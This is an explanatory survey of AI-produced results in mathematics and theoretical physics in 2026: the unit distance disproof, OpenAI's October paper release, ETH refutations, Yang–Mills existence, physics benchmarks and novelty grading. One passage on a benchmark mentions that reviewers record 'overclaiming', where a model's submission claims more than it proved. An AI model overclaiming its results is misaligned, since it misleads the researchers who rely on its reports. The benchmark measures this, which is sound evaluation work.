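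These factors are usually ideals, which stand in for numbers in fields where ordinary factorisation fails. The ideals of a field $K$ fall into a finite number of classes, $h(K)$. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified proof in which each pair of factors can appear in $k+1$ ways. That makes $(k+1)^f$ combinations, so at least one class must contain

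$$\frac{(k+1)^f}{h(K)}$$

of them or more. Dividing each combination in that class by a fixed one gives an actual number of the field. Dividing this number by its complex conjugate gives one at distance 1 from zero.

The points themselves are the elements of the field that fit inside a bounded window, slightly shifted. In the simplified proof, the window contains at most $B^f$ points, and twice the number of unit distances among them is at least $A^f$. Neither $A$ nor $B$ depends on $f$. So

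$$\frac{\log(2 \times \text{pairs})}{\log(\text{points})} \ge \frac{\log A}{\log B}$$

and the conjecture fails if $A$ is larger than $B$. A large enough $k$ ensures this, provided that $h(K)$ grows no faster than some fixed number to the power $f$. The proof therefore needs fields of ever higher degree in which $h(K)$ stays under control and the same prime keeps splitting. Algebraic number theorists already knew how to build them, with a construction called an infinite class field tower.

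Alon and colleagues traced most of the ingredients to earlier work:

| Ingredient | Earlier use | Role in the disproof |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points as Gaussian integers | Erdős's construction of 1946 | The simplest case of the new construction |
| Sorting ideals into classes | Ellenberg and Venkatesh obtained one special number this way | Yields exponentially many numbers at distance 1 |
| Infinite class field towers | Lenstra built codes from them, and Litsyn and Tsfasman built sphere packings | Supply fields of unlimited degree |
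| Primes that split all the way up a tower | Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna obtained infinitely many | The model used a weaker version with finitely many |

### What the specialists called new

Alon and colleagues describe letting the degree of the field grow without limit as a novel ingredient. High-degree fields were a natural choice for codes and sphere packings, which involve many dimensions, but the plane has only two. Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, divides the change into two steps. He says the first, fixing the primes and varying the field, is familiar in some parts of number theory. The second, varying the field along a tower of growing degree, is much less common, especially for a problem in a fixed dimension.

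Sawin explains why people could easily have missed the second step. The obvious way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose some other field, keep it fixed and use more and more primes. This gives exactly Erdős's bound whichever field one picks, so the calculation gives no reason to expect that a sequence of fields would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample with fields of bounded degree. He also thought of increasing the degree, but that seemed "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

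OpenAI published an abridged version of the model's reasoning. According to Shankar, the model spends most of it trying to construct a counterexample, running quickly through ideas from all over mathematics until it reaches the crucial one, which it then works out methodically. Victor Wang thinks the reasoning probably shows that the model used the papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. If so, the model recalled what was in them and discovered a use for it.

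The model's recall seems to have been incomplete. Its original proof balanced a large number of splitting primes against the size of the tower, an argument that Alon and colleagues call "unnecessarily subtle". The stronger theorem that Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had already published would have made the balancing unnecessary, and Sawin noticed that a single prime is enough. A model following a finished argument would be very unlikely to add this unnecessary step.

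Opinions differ on how much the new step is worth. Shankar concludes that current models are capable of "original ingenious ideas". In a cooler assessment, the Mathematical Association of America credits the model with using known strategies, being willing to suppose that Erdős was wrong, and persisting. Bloom was less surprised once he learned that the construction generalises Erdős's own. But he adds that to find it, someone would have had to spend serious time trying to disprove a conjecture that almost everyone believed, expect other number fields to help, and know enough class field theory to finish.

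Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if someone had assembled the nine a month earlier to look for a counterexample, they could have found one themselves in about the time they spent understanding the model's proof. Wood may be right, but the group would then have known from the start that a counterexample was worth looking for and that the search needed number theorists. She also says that without the model's proof nobody would have had a reason to assemble them. Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

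Timothy Gowers proposes a way to measure what such hints are worth. The difficulty of a proof would be roughly the smallest possible value of

$$2^k + t$$

where $k$ is the length in bits of the hints an expert receives and $t$ is the time the expert then needs to reconstruct the proof. The term $2^k$ is there because an expert could do without a 10-bit hint by trying all 1,024 possibilities. For the unit distance problem, Gowers's first hint is to look for a counterexample. This is formally a single bit, but worth more, since hardly anyone expected one to exist. A later hint, which Sawin suggested, is to try fields of increasing degree with primes of bounded size.

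Gowers guesses that the full list of hints is fairly short, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related problem about distances would have needed a much longer one, because it used several surprising ideas from elsewhere. Researchers could test these guesses by replacing the experts with models whose training cutoff is before May 2026 and counting how many hints the models need to find the disproof.

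Gowers was relieved to learn that the result was a counterexample, because he could imagine a model finding one by trying many things and getting lucky. The experts OpenAI consulted told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, that a proof of the conjecture would have been mathematically far richer. In an August 2026 comment reproduced in *OpenAI Model’s Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem* (Tsai, 2026), Gowers observed that the most notable results proved by language models had tended to be examples or counterexamples, a pattern that changed in October.

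### 372 results in one evening

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers, which TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) says it organised into 372 groups. An unreleased internal model had produced the results. Four days later Leech and colleagues went through the release and counted:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems posed to the model | About 4,000 |
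| Problems with a result | 372 |
| Solved in full | 63% of the 372, or about 234 |
| Solved in special cases | 27%, or about 100 |
| With a complete Lean proof | 42%, or about 156 |
| Settled by a counterexample | 78 |
| Proofs withdrawn | 3 |
| Proofs repaired | 14 |
| Results published with their prompts | 10 |

The model fully solved about 6% of the problems and made some progress on another 3%. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, so Gowers's observation no longer holds for the release as a whole. Leech and colleagues think at least three of the results are worthy of a Fields Medal. They also consider 14 repairs normal for research at this level.

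Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) puts the share with formal proofs lower, at about a third. OpenAI had promised to add formalisations as it obtained them, so the two counts may be from different days. The share should be easy to raise. Anthropic's agents took 11 days in September to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and by November the company could do it in 30 hours.

At first, the papers did little to show where their ideas came from. Bill Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, describes most of them as hard to read even for experts. The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately, and Gasarch's co-blogger Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a more readable version. Tao had complained in August that AI-written mathematics often covers trivial points at length but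 treats the most novel steps too briefly or even obscures them. Readers need to find those steps to judge what is new.

Gasarch mocks the idea that AI is "merely combining known ideas and writing up the proofs badly" while most mathematicians have new ideas and write them up well.

### One mathematician's trick in two new places

Some mathematicians recognised their own work in the release. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected first impressions, including one from Roman Sauer. His favourite trick is to replace a manifold, a space that looks flat from close up, with a measurable foliated object, made of many thin layers. The construction comes from ergodic theory, and Sauer likes to use it where nobody expects it.

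Sauer had used the trick in a paper with Sabine Braun about a large-scale notion of curvature, and Hannah Alpert later extended that work in another paper. The trick and the two papers appeared in the model's solutions to problems 207 and 335, which Sauer says "could not be farther apart". Sauer was stunned and called the solutions deeply creative.

The trick clearly came from the literature, but the model applied it to two open problems that had little to do with each other. A model that could only repeat published arguments would have used the trick on questions where mathematicians had already used it. As far as anyone knows, the model itself recognised that the trick was relevant to the open problems. This is recombination, and since the solutions were new to the field, it is also discovery.

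Sauer does this kind of thing too. Sauer repeats an old saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. By that standard, the model is unusual because it can use every mathematician's tricks.

This is strong evidence, because Sauer knows better than anyone where the trick had been used before. But the reaction came within two days of the release, too early for anyone to have worked through the proofs in detail. The trick may also have been the easy part of one or both solutions. This is hard to judge because, on Gowers's measure, "Try Sauer's construction" would be a very short hint for Sauer but a long one for an expert on problem 207 who had never heard of it.

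### A strip with no zeros

One of the most celebrated results in the release concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The relevant zeros all have a real part between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis says that it is always 1/2. Before October, nobody had ruled out zeros in any vertical strip of this region, however narrow. The model proved in 199 pages that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8, so the result rules out a quarter of the region.

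It follows that the number of primes below $x$ differs from its predicted value by at most roughly $x^{7/8}$. If $x$ is $10^{16}$, this bound is about $10^{14}$, compared with about $10^{8}$ under the full hypothesis.

Leech and colleagues examined where the paper's ideas came from. The paper proves a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers that have no small prime factors or meet some similar condition. It describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. One commentator they quote replied "nothing much" when asked what was original in it, but the number theorist Frank Calegari called it an intermediate result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH" (the Riemann hypothesis).

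Both judgments can be right, since the commentator was talking about the methods and Calegari about the result. A proof can use mostly known methods to establish a result that specialists thought inaccessible. But the paper's own description of its contribution is weaker evidence than the specialists' account of the unit distance proof, because the model or the company wrote that description, though at least the sieve was new.

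The result also makes it harder to trace the ideas in the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which followed about six weeks later, in November. By then the October paper was public and other mathematicians were already building on it, so it is a possible source of those ideas.

Another of the October proofs concerns a version of Hilbert's tenth problem. The question is whether an algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. The natural way to transfer that result is to find a suitable formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions, but nobody had found one. The model's 62-page proof relies instead on two other new theorems from the same release. The model could not have reproduced those theorems from the literature, although they probably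 have known ingredients of their own.

### Two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October OpenAI announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) and published it with a Lean formalisation, as Popular AI (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* Anthropic posted a refutation at about the same time. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. You are given $n$ switches and a list of conditions, each involving three of the switches, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on", and must decide whether the switches can be set so that every condition holds.

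Trying every setting takes $2^n$ steps. Cleverer methods take fewer, but ETH is the hypothesis that, for some fixed $\delta > 0$, no algorithm solves every puzzle in $2^{\delta n}$ steps. Researchers had relied on ETH to argue that many other problems must be slow to solve. Refuting it means that for every $\delta > 0$, however small, some algorithm solves every puzzle in $2^{\delta n}$ steps. That doesn't give a practical shortcut or show that P equals NP, which would require an algorithm whose running time grows only like a power of $n$.

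Two companies' systems reached the same result at nearly the same time, which suggests that the necessary pieces were in the literature they share. But a rumour could also have helped. Most experts would have believed ETH, as they believed Erdős's conjecture. A team that heard somebody had refuted ETH would have known to look for a disproof, which was Gowers's first hint, without learning anything about the method.

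By 22 November, Siggy (2026) had roughly outlined the disproof for general readers in a blog post, *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*. A week later, Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a simpler refutation had appeared. Shorter proofs make it easier to find the key step and then search the literature for it. But an elementary proof can still contain a new idea, and a simple argument found a month after the first one doesn't show that the first was easy to find.

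### What announced successes leave out

Epoch AI calls results like the unit distance disproof an "existence proof" that AI can make significant contributions to mathematics. One success is enough to show this, but predicting how the same model would do on the next problem requires information that announcements often omit: how many other problems the model failed to solve, how much all the attempts cost, how much people helped, what the model had already seen, and how other models would have done.

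**Unreported failures.** When OpenAI announced the unit distance result, it said it had tried the model on "a collection of Erdős problems" but did not say how many. Its August release of ten solutions also left out the failures, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). A Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), quoted a rumour from a mathematics blog that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get those ten. That would be a success rate of 2%, but nobody has confirmed the rumour.

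The October release reduced this weakness most. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing statistics on the number of problems attempted, and the figure of 4,000 lets readers calculate a success rate. Two days later, the mathematician Henry Wilton complained in Proofs and Prompts that OpenAI had not shared its failure rates or how it had selected the problems. The complaint about failure rates is only partly fair, but the one about selection matters a great deal. Leech and colleagues mention a success rate of 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement, compared with 9% in October. A newer model is unlikely to be five times worse, so the difference probably reflects the choice of problems.

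**Undisclosed cost.** OpenAI says that the average October result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at 100 to 1,000 dollars. That average covers only the successes. If the failed attempts used just as much, the computing per result rises by a factor of about 11 (4,000/372), to about 32 hours, or 1,100 to 11,000 dollars. The average per full solution would be about 51 hours. The real figures could be higher, because a model that doesn't find a proof may keep going until its budget runs out.

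Individual results also vary widely around the average. Leech and colleagues report that the zeta result did not come from the standard procedure, and they infer that it used far more computing. OpenAI said the August solutions cost less than $2,000 each. If the rumour about 500 problems is true and each failure cost as much, the total is closer to $100,000 per solution.

**Unknown human help.** The published account of the unit distance proof is unusually clear about who did what. The model wrote the mathematical argument in one go, and people then used OpenAI's programming tool Codex to improve the presentation. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof. For the August release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that staff helped prepare the manuscripts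 and the Lean proofs, but the system generated the arguments.

In October OpenAI said that almost all the results came from a single AI agent and a single prompt. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes Scientific American's comparison with the company's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which took 10,000 agents and millions of dollars. Using a single prompt leaves people much less room to steer the work, but the prompt can still contain a hint. For example, asking for a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture would have given away Gowers's first bit. OpenAI published only ten of the prompts, so outsiders can't check the other 362 results for such hints.

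It also published summaries of the model's reasoning for the same ten. These are less useful than a full record would be, because whoever or whatever wrote them chose what to leave out. The account that accompanied the August proofs was even weaker. According to Willison, a language model wrote a document that "reconstructs how the proof came together" from unpublished reasoning.

**Unknown contamination.** OpenAI has not disclosed the training data for its internal models, and the October release revealed little about it. For a famous open problem, that data can't include a published solution, but it may include an unpublished draft, a lecture or a partial result that contained the main idea. First Proof's contributors took care to keep their solutions out of AI companies' records of users' chats, but nobody has taken comparable care with open problems in general.

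Another risk is that a problem was already solved and the solution forgotten, as happened with some of the Erdős problems. The risk should be much lower for problems as closely watched as Hilbert's tenth, but a list of 4,000 problems must include many that few people have studied.

A missing citation doesn't help show whether a model recalled an idea or discovered it. Wood points out that when a person leaves out closely related work, mathematicians normally assume that the person didn't know it, whereas a language model is in some sense familiar with everything in its training data. The model's paper on unit distances did not properly reference the earlier ideas it resembles, which in a human paper might have suggested independent invention.

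**These results don't provide a proper comparison across models.** After checking the unit distance proof, OpenAI measured how often its models could solve the problem with different amounts of computing, but it tested only its own models. In October the model was unreleased, so nobody else could run it on other problems or give competing models the same budget and prompts. The two refutations of ETH come closest to a comparison, but the companies had not agreed on a problem or a budget in advance. Tests with a fixed set of open problems allow a proper comparison.

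## Tests and claimed discoveries in theoretical physics

Once Lean accepts a proof, mathematicians can ask whether its ideas are new, but physicists often can't first establish that a result is right. Douglas (2026) points out in *Axioms for physical reasoning* that most results in theoretical physics are not theorems, and that physicists accept them because they trust the arguments. Smidt (2026) adds in *Physics Is Different* that standards of evidence vary from one part of physics to another.

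### What a correct calculation leaves open

Much of theoretical physics uses an approximation called perturbation theory. Physicists start from a problem they can solve exactly, such as particles that don't affect one another, and add the effect of a weak force as a series of corrections. Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, explain that this series often fails to converge however weak the force is, and that physicists usually take the next correction as a rough estimate of the error. Some effects never appear in the series at all. If $g$ is the strength of the force, an effect of size

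$$e^{-1/g}$$

contributes exactly zero to every correction, yet it is about 0.00005 when $g$ is 0.1 and 0.37 when $g$ is 1. A model could therefore compute every correction without a mistake and still get the physics wrong.

A grader who accepted only rigorous deductions would also have rejected some famous discoveries. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) gives the example of Robert Laughlin, who in 1983 explained the fractional quantum Hall effect, a strange behaviour of electrons in a strong magnetic field, by guessing a formula for the joint state of all the electrons. He won a Nobel Prize for this work. The grader would have rejected Kenneth Wilson and Michael Fisher's work on phase transitions in three dimensions too, because they solved the problem in $4-\varepsilon$ dimensions, where $\varepsilon$ is small, and then set $\varepsilon$ to 1.

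As a partial remedy, Douglas proposes writing the physical assumptions into Lean as explicit axioms and having it check that the conclusion follows from them. Douglas did this for a well-known result by Nathan Seiberg and Edward Witten about a relative of the theory of the nuclear forces. Anyone who doubts the result can then argue about a short list of assumptions instead of a long derivation. But Lean can't check whether the assumptions are true of nature, so a derivation can be new and correct without describing our world. The theory that Seiberg and Witten solved, for example, contains kinds of particles that nobody has ever observed.

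### CritPt and TPBench

Test makers avoid most of these difficulties by asking for calculations with a definite answer. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test, CritPt ("Complex Research using Integrated Thinking – Physics Test"). It has 71 research challenges, also split into 190 smaller tasks. More than 50 physicists at 30 institutions, from senior doctoral students to professors, wrote the problems. They consider the challenges about as hard as the warm-up exercises a supervisor gives a new graduate student.

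All the problems are new and unpublished, and Zhu and colleagues keep the solutions to 70 of the 71 challenges private. Many of the problems modify a published result, apply a known method to a particular system, or ask for an intermediate step that a paper left out, so solving these is mostly recombination. The contributors avoided answers such as 0, 1/2 and $\pi$, because physical quantities take these values so often that a model could guess them. The answers are numbers, formulas or short pieces of Python code, and a program grades them, allowing for rounding errors and equivalent formulas.

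TPBench is a smaller test by Chung and colleagues, a group of physicists and computer scientists mostly at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Its 57 problems range from undergraduate exercises to 11 research problems in particle physics and cosmology. The group wrote almost half of the problems for the test and took most of the rest from unpublished research and private course material. The few they took from very recent papers protect less well against recall. They also published ten of the problems with solutions, which newer models may have seen.

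One of the ten, at the second-highest level of difficulty, is about entanglement between harmonic oscillators in their lowest-energy state. A simple problem of this kind has two equal weights of mass 1, each on its own spring with natural frequency $\omega$, and a third spring of stiffness $\kappa$ that joins them. The task is to find how strongly quantum mechanics entangles the two weights. The first step is to work with the sum and the difference of their positions, because each of these oscillates independently of the other, with frequencies

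$$\omega_+ = \omega, \qquad \omega_- = \sqrt{\omega^2 + 2\kappa}$$

The lowest-energy state is a bell curve in each. Averaging over all the positions of the second weight leaves a description of the first alone, with a "purity" of

$$P = \frac{2\sqrt{\omega_+\,\omega_-}}{\omega_+ + \omega_-}$$

A purity of 1 means no entanglement, which is what the formula gives when $\kappa$ is 0. If $\kappa$ is $4\omega^2$, then $\omega_-$ is $3\omega$ and the purity is about 0.87. In TPBench, the model submits its formula as a Python function, and a program compares the function's output with the correct solution's. The program can therefore accept any equivalent formula, but a formula missing the factor 2 in front of $\kappa$ would fail. Every step is in textbooks, and the difficulty is choosing the right steps and making no mistakes.

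In early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini solved about half of TPBench's graduate-level problems and a few of its research problems. That September, GPT-5 averaged 5.7% on CritPt, or 12.6% when it could run code and search the web. Sous reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32% a year later and that GPT-6 Astra did no better.

Those scores suggest that research physics is still hard for the leading models, but flaws in the tests may partly explain them. Sous and colleagues had physicists at Yale University audit leading physics benchmarks, and concluded that the evaluations were broken and that the models were close to the maximum score. Private answer keys may make this problem worse, because outside physicists can't check them for mistakes.

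### Fifty unpublished calculations

Something similar happened on a newer test. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, gave a leading model a problem he had solved but never published. The model got it wrong but did better than he expected. Raju and a colleague then asked other physicists for similar problems, each of which would take a leading specialist about a day to solve. According to *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, collecting the problems took about half a year, and they had to become harder with each new generation of models.

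The result was *TheoPhysEval* (2026), a set of 50 problems. In September 2026, leading models solved about 60% of them. GPT-6 Astra then solved nearly 90%, with one prompt per problem and at an average cost of less than three dollars per correct answer. Raju's team showed Astra the human solutions to find out where it had gone wrong on the rest. Astra replied that most of the mistakes were in the human solutions, and several contributors checked their work and found that Astra was right. The corrected score was 49 out of 50, and the one remaining problem was something of a trick question.

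The rise from nearly 90% to 98% means that about five of the 50 human answers were wrong. It is also good evidence that Astra worked out its answers to those problems, because a model that had seen the contributors' answers would probably have repeated their errors. But the team seems to have looked for errors only where the model and the humans disagreed, so any mistake they shared would remain. With only 50 problems, a score of 49 is also compatible with a true success rate as low as 89%.

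Raju told Kagan-Kans that there would be no second version: "We've kind of hit the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do." Raju thinks people can keep giving models open research questions, but doesn't consider that an evaluation.

*OpenProblemBench* (2026) tests models on open problems in the theoretical sciences. Four other AI models independently review each submission and class it as solved, partly solved or unsolved. The reviewers may redo calculations and check sources, but must not fill gaps in the argument. They also record overclaiming, where a submission claims to have shown more than it has. This is useful to know about a model, but experts would still have to confirm anything classed as solved, as with AI-reviewed answers to mathematical conjectures.

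### Gluon amplitudes that should have been zero

The best-documented physics result from early 2026 concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. A gluon's spin can point along its direction of motion (plus) or against it (minus). Physicists use a number called a scattering amplitude to calculate how likely particles are to interact in a given way. According to textbooks, the amplitude at "tree level", which includes only the simplest diagrams of the interaction, is zero if one gluon is minus and the rest are plus, except when there are only three gluons.

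*The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) gives the standard argument. The amplitude is proportional to

$$p^2 \times J$$

where $p$ is the momentum of the minus gluon and $J$ is a quantity that depends on the plus gluons. Gluons have no mass, so $p^2$ is zero and the whole product seems to vanish. But the argument fails if $J$ is infinite, which can happen when the gluons are "half-collinear". Each momentum can be split into two mathematical halves, and in this arrangement one of the halves points the same way for every gluon. With more than three gluons, this requires complex-valued momenta or a spacetime with two dimensions of time, so it doesn't occur in a particle accelerator.

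In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), the physicists Alfredo Guevara, Andrew Strominger and David Skinner, with colleagues at OpenAI, showed that the half-collinear amplitudes don't vanish. The human authors chose the question and worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, but the expressions quickly became unmanageable. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, found a pattern and conjectured a formula for any number of gluons. According to NE Herald's *GPT-5.2 cracks a theoretical physics puzzle that stumped scientists for years*, which relays OpenAI's account, an internal version of the model then took about 12 hours to arrive at the same formula and prove it.

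The Quantum Insider's *AI Scientist Spots What Physicists Missed in Gluon Scattering* (2026) explains that the formula holds in a region called R1, where one minus gluon turns into many plus gluons. The formula is a product of simple factors and is positive, negative or zero depending on how the momenta line up. The researchers also checked it against the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard method for building amplitudes for many gluons from amplitudes for fewer.

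A follow-up on gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, shows how large such a simplification can be. In *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), the full expression for the amplitude of five gravitons expands into 44 terms. In one region, all of this reduces to

$$\big([21]+[31]+[41]\big)\big([32]+[42]\big)[43]$$

where each bracket, such as $[21]$, is a number calculated from the momenta of two particles. Once somebody has written this down, a physicist can check it against the 44 terms, but it is much harder to see it in them.

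The model could hardly have recalled the gluon formula, because the special cases it started from were new. The formula is therefore a discovery, made jointly by people and the model. GPT-5.2 contributed substantially by extrapolating from examples and supplying a proof, but the physicists had already found where to look. A harder test would have been to give the model the textbook argument and ask when it fails. The result also has no direct experimental test. Krys explains in *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity* that physicists normally compare the probabilities they calculate from amplitudes with measurements at accelerators such as the Large Hadron Collider.

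### A disputed idea about quantum mechanics

Everyone could agree on what the formula in the gluon work was supposed to describe. There was no such agreement in a late-2025 dispute over *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2025), which the physicist Stephen Hsu published in *Physics Letters B*. Hsu announced that the paper's main idea had come from GPT-5.

Ordinary quantum mechanics is linear, which means that when a state is a sum of two others, each part evolves as if the other were absent. Physicists have long wondered whether the true law contains small nonlinear terms. Around 1990, Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski showed that some nonlinear theories would let people send signals faster than light, which conflicts with relativity.

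GPT-5 suggested studying the question with an equation from the 1940s by Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger, which moves a quantum state forward in time one small patch of space at a time. If two places $x$ and $y$ are too far apart for light to pass between them in the time available, observers can disagree about which patch moved first, so the order must not matter. If $H(x)$ is the energy density at $x$, ordinary quantum theory satisfies this condition when

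$$H(x)H(y) - H(y)H(x) = 0$$

In a nonlinear theory, $H$ also depends on the state, so a step at $x$ might change $H(y)$. Hsu derived extra terms to account for this and concluded that nonlinear theories violate the condition.

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, objected that the condition essentially tests whether a theory is local, not whether it is nonlinear. A theory is local if what happens at a place depends only on conditions there. For example, suppose that $H(x)$ depends on the state only through the average value of something measurable at $x$. An ordinary step at a distant $y$ leaves that average unchanged, so the extra terms are zero and the theory passes the test even though it is nonlinear.

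Hsu defended the paper. The best argument for it is that the extra terms arise only when $H$ depends on the state, so the condition goes beyond the old one for linear theories. But if Oppenheim is right, GPT-5 combined an old equation with an old question in a way that looked natural but answered a different question. Neither peer review nor a proof assistant could settle this, because the algebra can be correct while the physicists disagree about which condition answers the original question.

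### The existence of Yang–Mills theory

The Yang–Mills result has much firmer support. In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a type of theory that turned out to describe every fundamental force except gravity (4gravitons, 2026, *Yang-Mills Exists*). Physicists have used it successfully for decades with approximations and computer simulations, but nobody had shown that the full quantum theory makes sense without them. Mathematical physicists had shown this only for simpler theories, and few people worked on Yang–Mills because it seemed too difficult and not very urgent.

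It is also the first part of one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. Quigg (2013), in *Beyond Confinement*, quotes the official statement by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten. It asks for a proof that a non-trivial Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions for a large class of underlying symmetries, and that the theory has a "mass gap". If empty space has energy 0, a mass gap means that there is some $\Delta > 0$ such that every other state has energy

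$$E \ge \Delta$$

Gluons themselves have no mass, so this says that anything made purely of gluons must have some.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of existence for pure Yang–Mills theory, which contains force carriers but no matter such as quarks. The mass gap remains open. OpenAI had sent its material to David Gross, who won a Nobel Prize for work on Yang–Mills theory. Gross formed a committee with Douglas, Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* describes a claim that also covers quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks and gluons, and ways to complete the Standard Model of particle physics.

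The committee's main task was to establish that the Lean proof was about Yang–Mills theory. In early November, Douglas and colleagues were comparing its definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. A theory in which particles never interact satisfies many of the usual axioms, so a theorem that only showed that some theory satisfies them might be easy to prove and have nothing to do with the nuclear forces. OpenAI's first theorem was much better than that, but it still did not quite identify the theory as Yang–Mills, so the committee devised stronger tests.

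Lausson (2026), in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*, reports that the committee announced on 9 November that it was putting the proof online. Three days later, Antipov (2026), in *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик*, wrote that nobody could yet fully follow the proof, which is 1,147 pages long. On 25 November the committee released the rest of OpenAI's material and marked it as unassessed, so the committee's acceptance does not cover the wider claims.

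In their statement that day, Douglas and colleagues don't name the earlier work that the submission failed to credit properly. But they treat the inadequate attribution as a reason to hold such material back for a short, fixed time, so that it can appear with an account of what it does and doesn't establish. They plan to review the attribution in all the claimed proofs they receive and to recruit more experts to help.

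Proper citations would show which parts of the construction are old. Without them, readers can't tell whether the model finished a programme that people had nearly completed or overcame an obstacle that had stopped everyone. As with the unit distance proof, specialists will have to work out for themselves where the parts came from, but this proof is far longer.

### What physicists would count as a discovery

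Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) reports that most physicists regard the proof of Yang–Mills existence, a problem that was open for decades, as confirming what they already assumed. It also reports that AI has made no generally recognised major discovery in physics, and puts physics 6 to 12 months behind mathematics in this respect.

The physicists Kagan-Kans interviewed mostly value AI for other things. Juan Maldacena, a leading theorist, uses OpenAI's models for calculations and literature searches. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who contributed one of the wrong answers to TheoPhysEval, now gives Astra one old paper a day to check, and it has comments on nearly all of them. Finding an error that nobody had noticed adds new knowledge, even if few people would call it a discovery.

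Recreating earlier work is harder to interpret. Kagan-Kans also describes a Turkish physicist who said that Claude Opus 5.5 had reproduced the core of his doctoral thesis in ten hours. The original had taken a year and 500 pages of calculations by hand. The calculation is impressive, but theses and the papers based on them are often online, so the model may have had access to the result.

According to Physics World, Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking in a personal capacity, disagreed strongly with the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz about whether AI can advance physics. Schwartz runs large numbers of AI agents in his own research. Ginsberg said that asking good questions is the essence of physics, that only humans have done this so far, and that language models "generate the consensus response to hard questions".

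Ginsberg's point about consensus looks too strong after 2026, at least for mathematics, where models have refuted conjectures that almost every expert believed. His point about questions is better supported, since people chose the problem in all three cases above. Chung and colleagues likewise distinguish solving a problem from the "theoretical taste" needed to judge which results are interesting. They also note that most new physics research is incremental and combines earlier work.

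A post on the physics blog 4gravitons discusses a result that Anthropic's Claude Science produced for about 1,000 dollars. The blogger considers the result a significant next step in an existing research programme. He thinks it shows a lot about what an ordinary theorist can now do with a small budget, though we can learn little from it about whether AI can make a field-defining breakthrough.

Physicists have the least evidence to work with in quantum gravity, the search for a theory that unites quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity. Kagan-Kans notes that the field's deepest questions are so open that it is unclear how quickly AI can help with them. Huxiu reports that a researcher has already used GPT-6 Astra to develop a new proposal. The proposal may be original and mathematically consistent, but measuring quantum effects of gravity would take machines far beyond current technology,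 so for now no experiment can show whether it is true.

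## How experts and AI judges rate novelty

A program can check a proof, and a search may turn up an old paper, but a few specialists, or sometimes other AI models, still have to read the result and decide whether its ideas are new. If two specialists often disagree about the same idea, one specialist's verdict of "novel" is weak evidence.

### Grading a result with a letter and a number

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, proposed a two-part grade for AI-assisted mathematics. The letter gives the machine's share of the work. H means that people produced the core mathematics, C that people and AI both contributed something essential, and A that the AI produced the core without essential human help. The number runs from 0 to 4. The team graded its own results, and all those in this table got an A:

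| Level | Requirement | Results by the agent Aletheia |
|---|---|---|
| 0, negligible novelty | Suitable for a mathematical Olympiad or as a doctoral student's exercise | Erdős problems 652, 654, 935 and 1040 |
| 1, minor novelty | A new result, but not enough for a professional research paper | Erdős problem 1051 |
| 2, publication grade | Publishable in a respectable research journal | A paper on eigenweights |
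| 3, major advance | At the level of the five leading general journals | None |
| 4, landmark breakthrough | Important for a generation | None |

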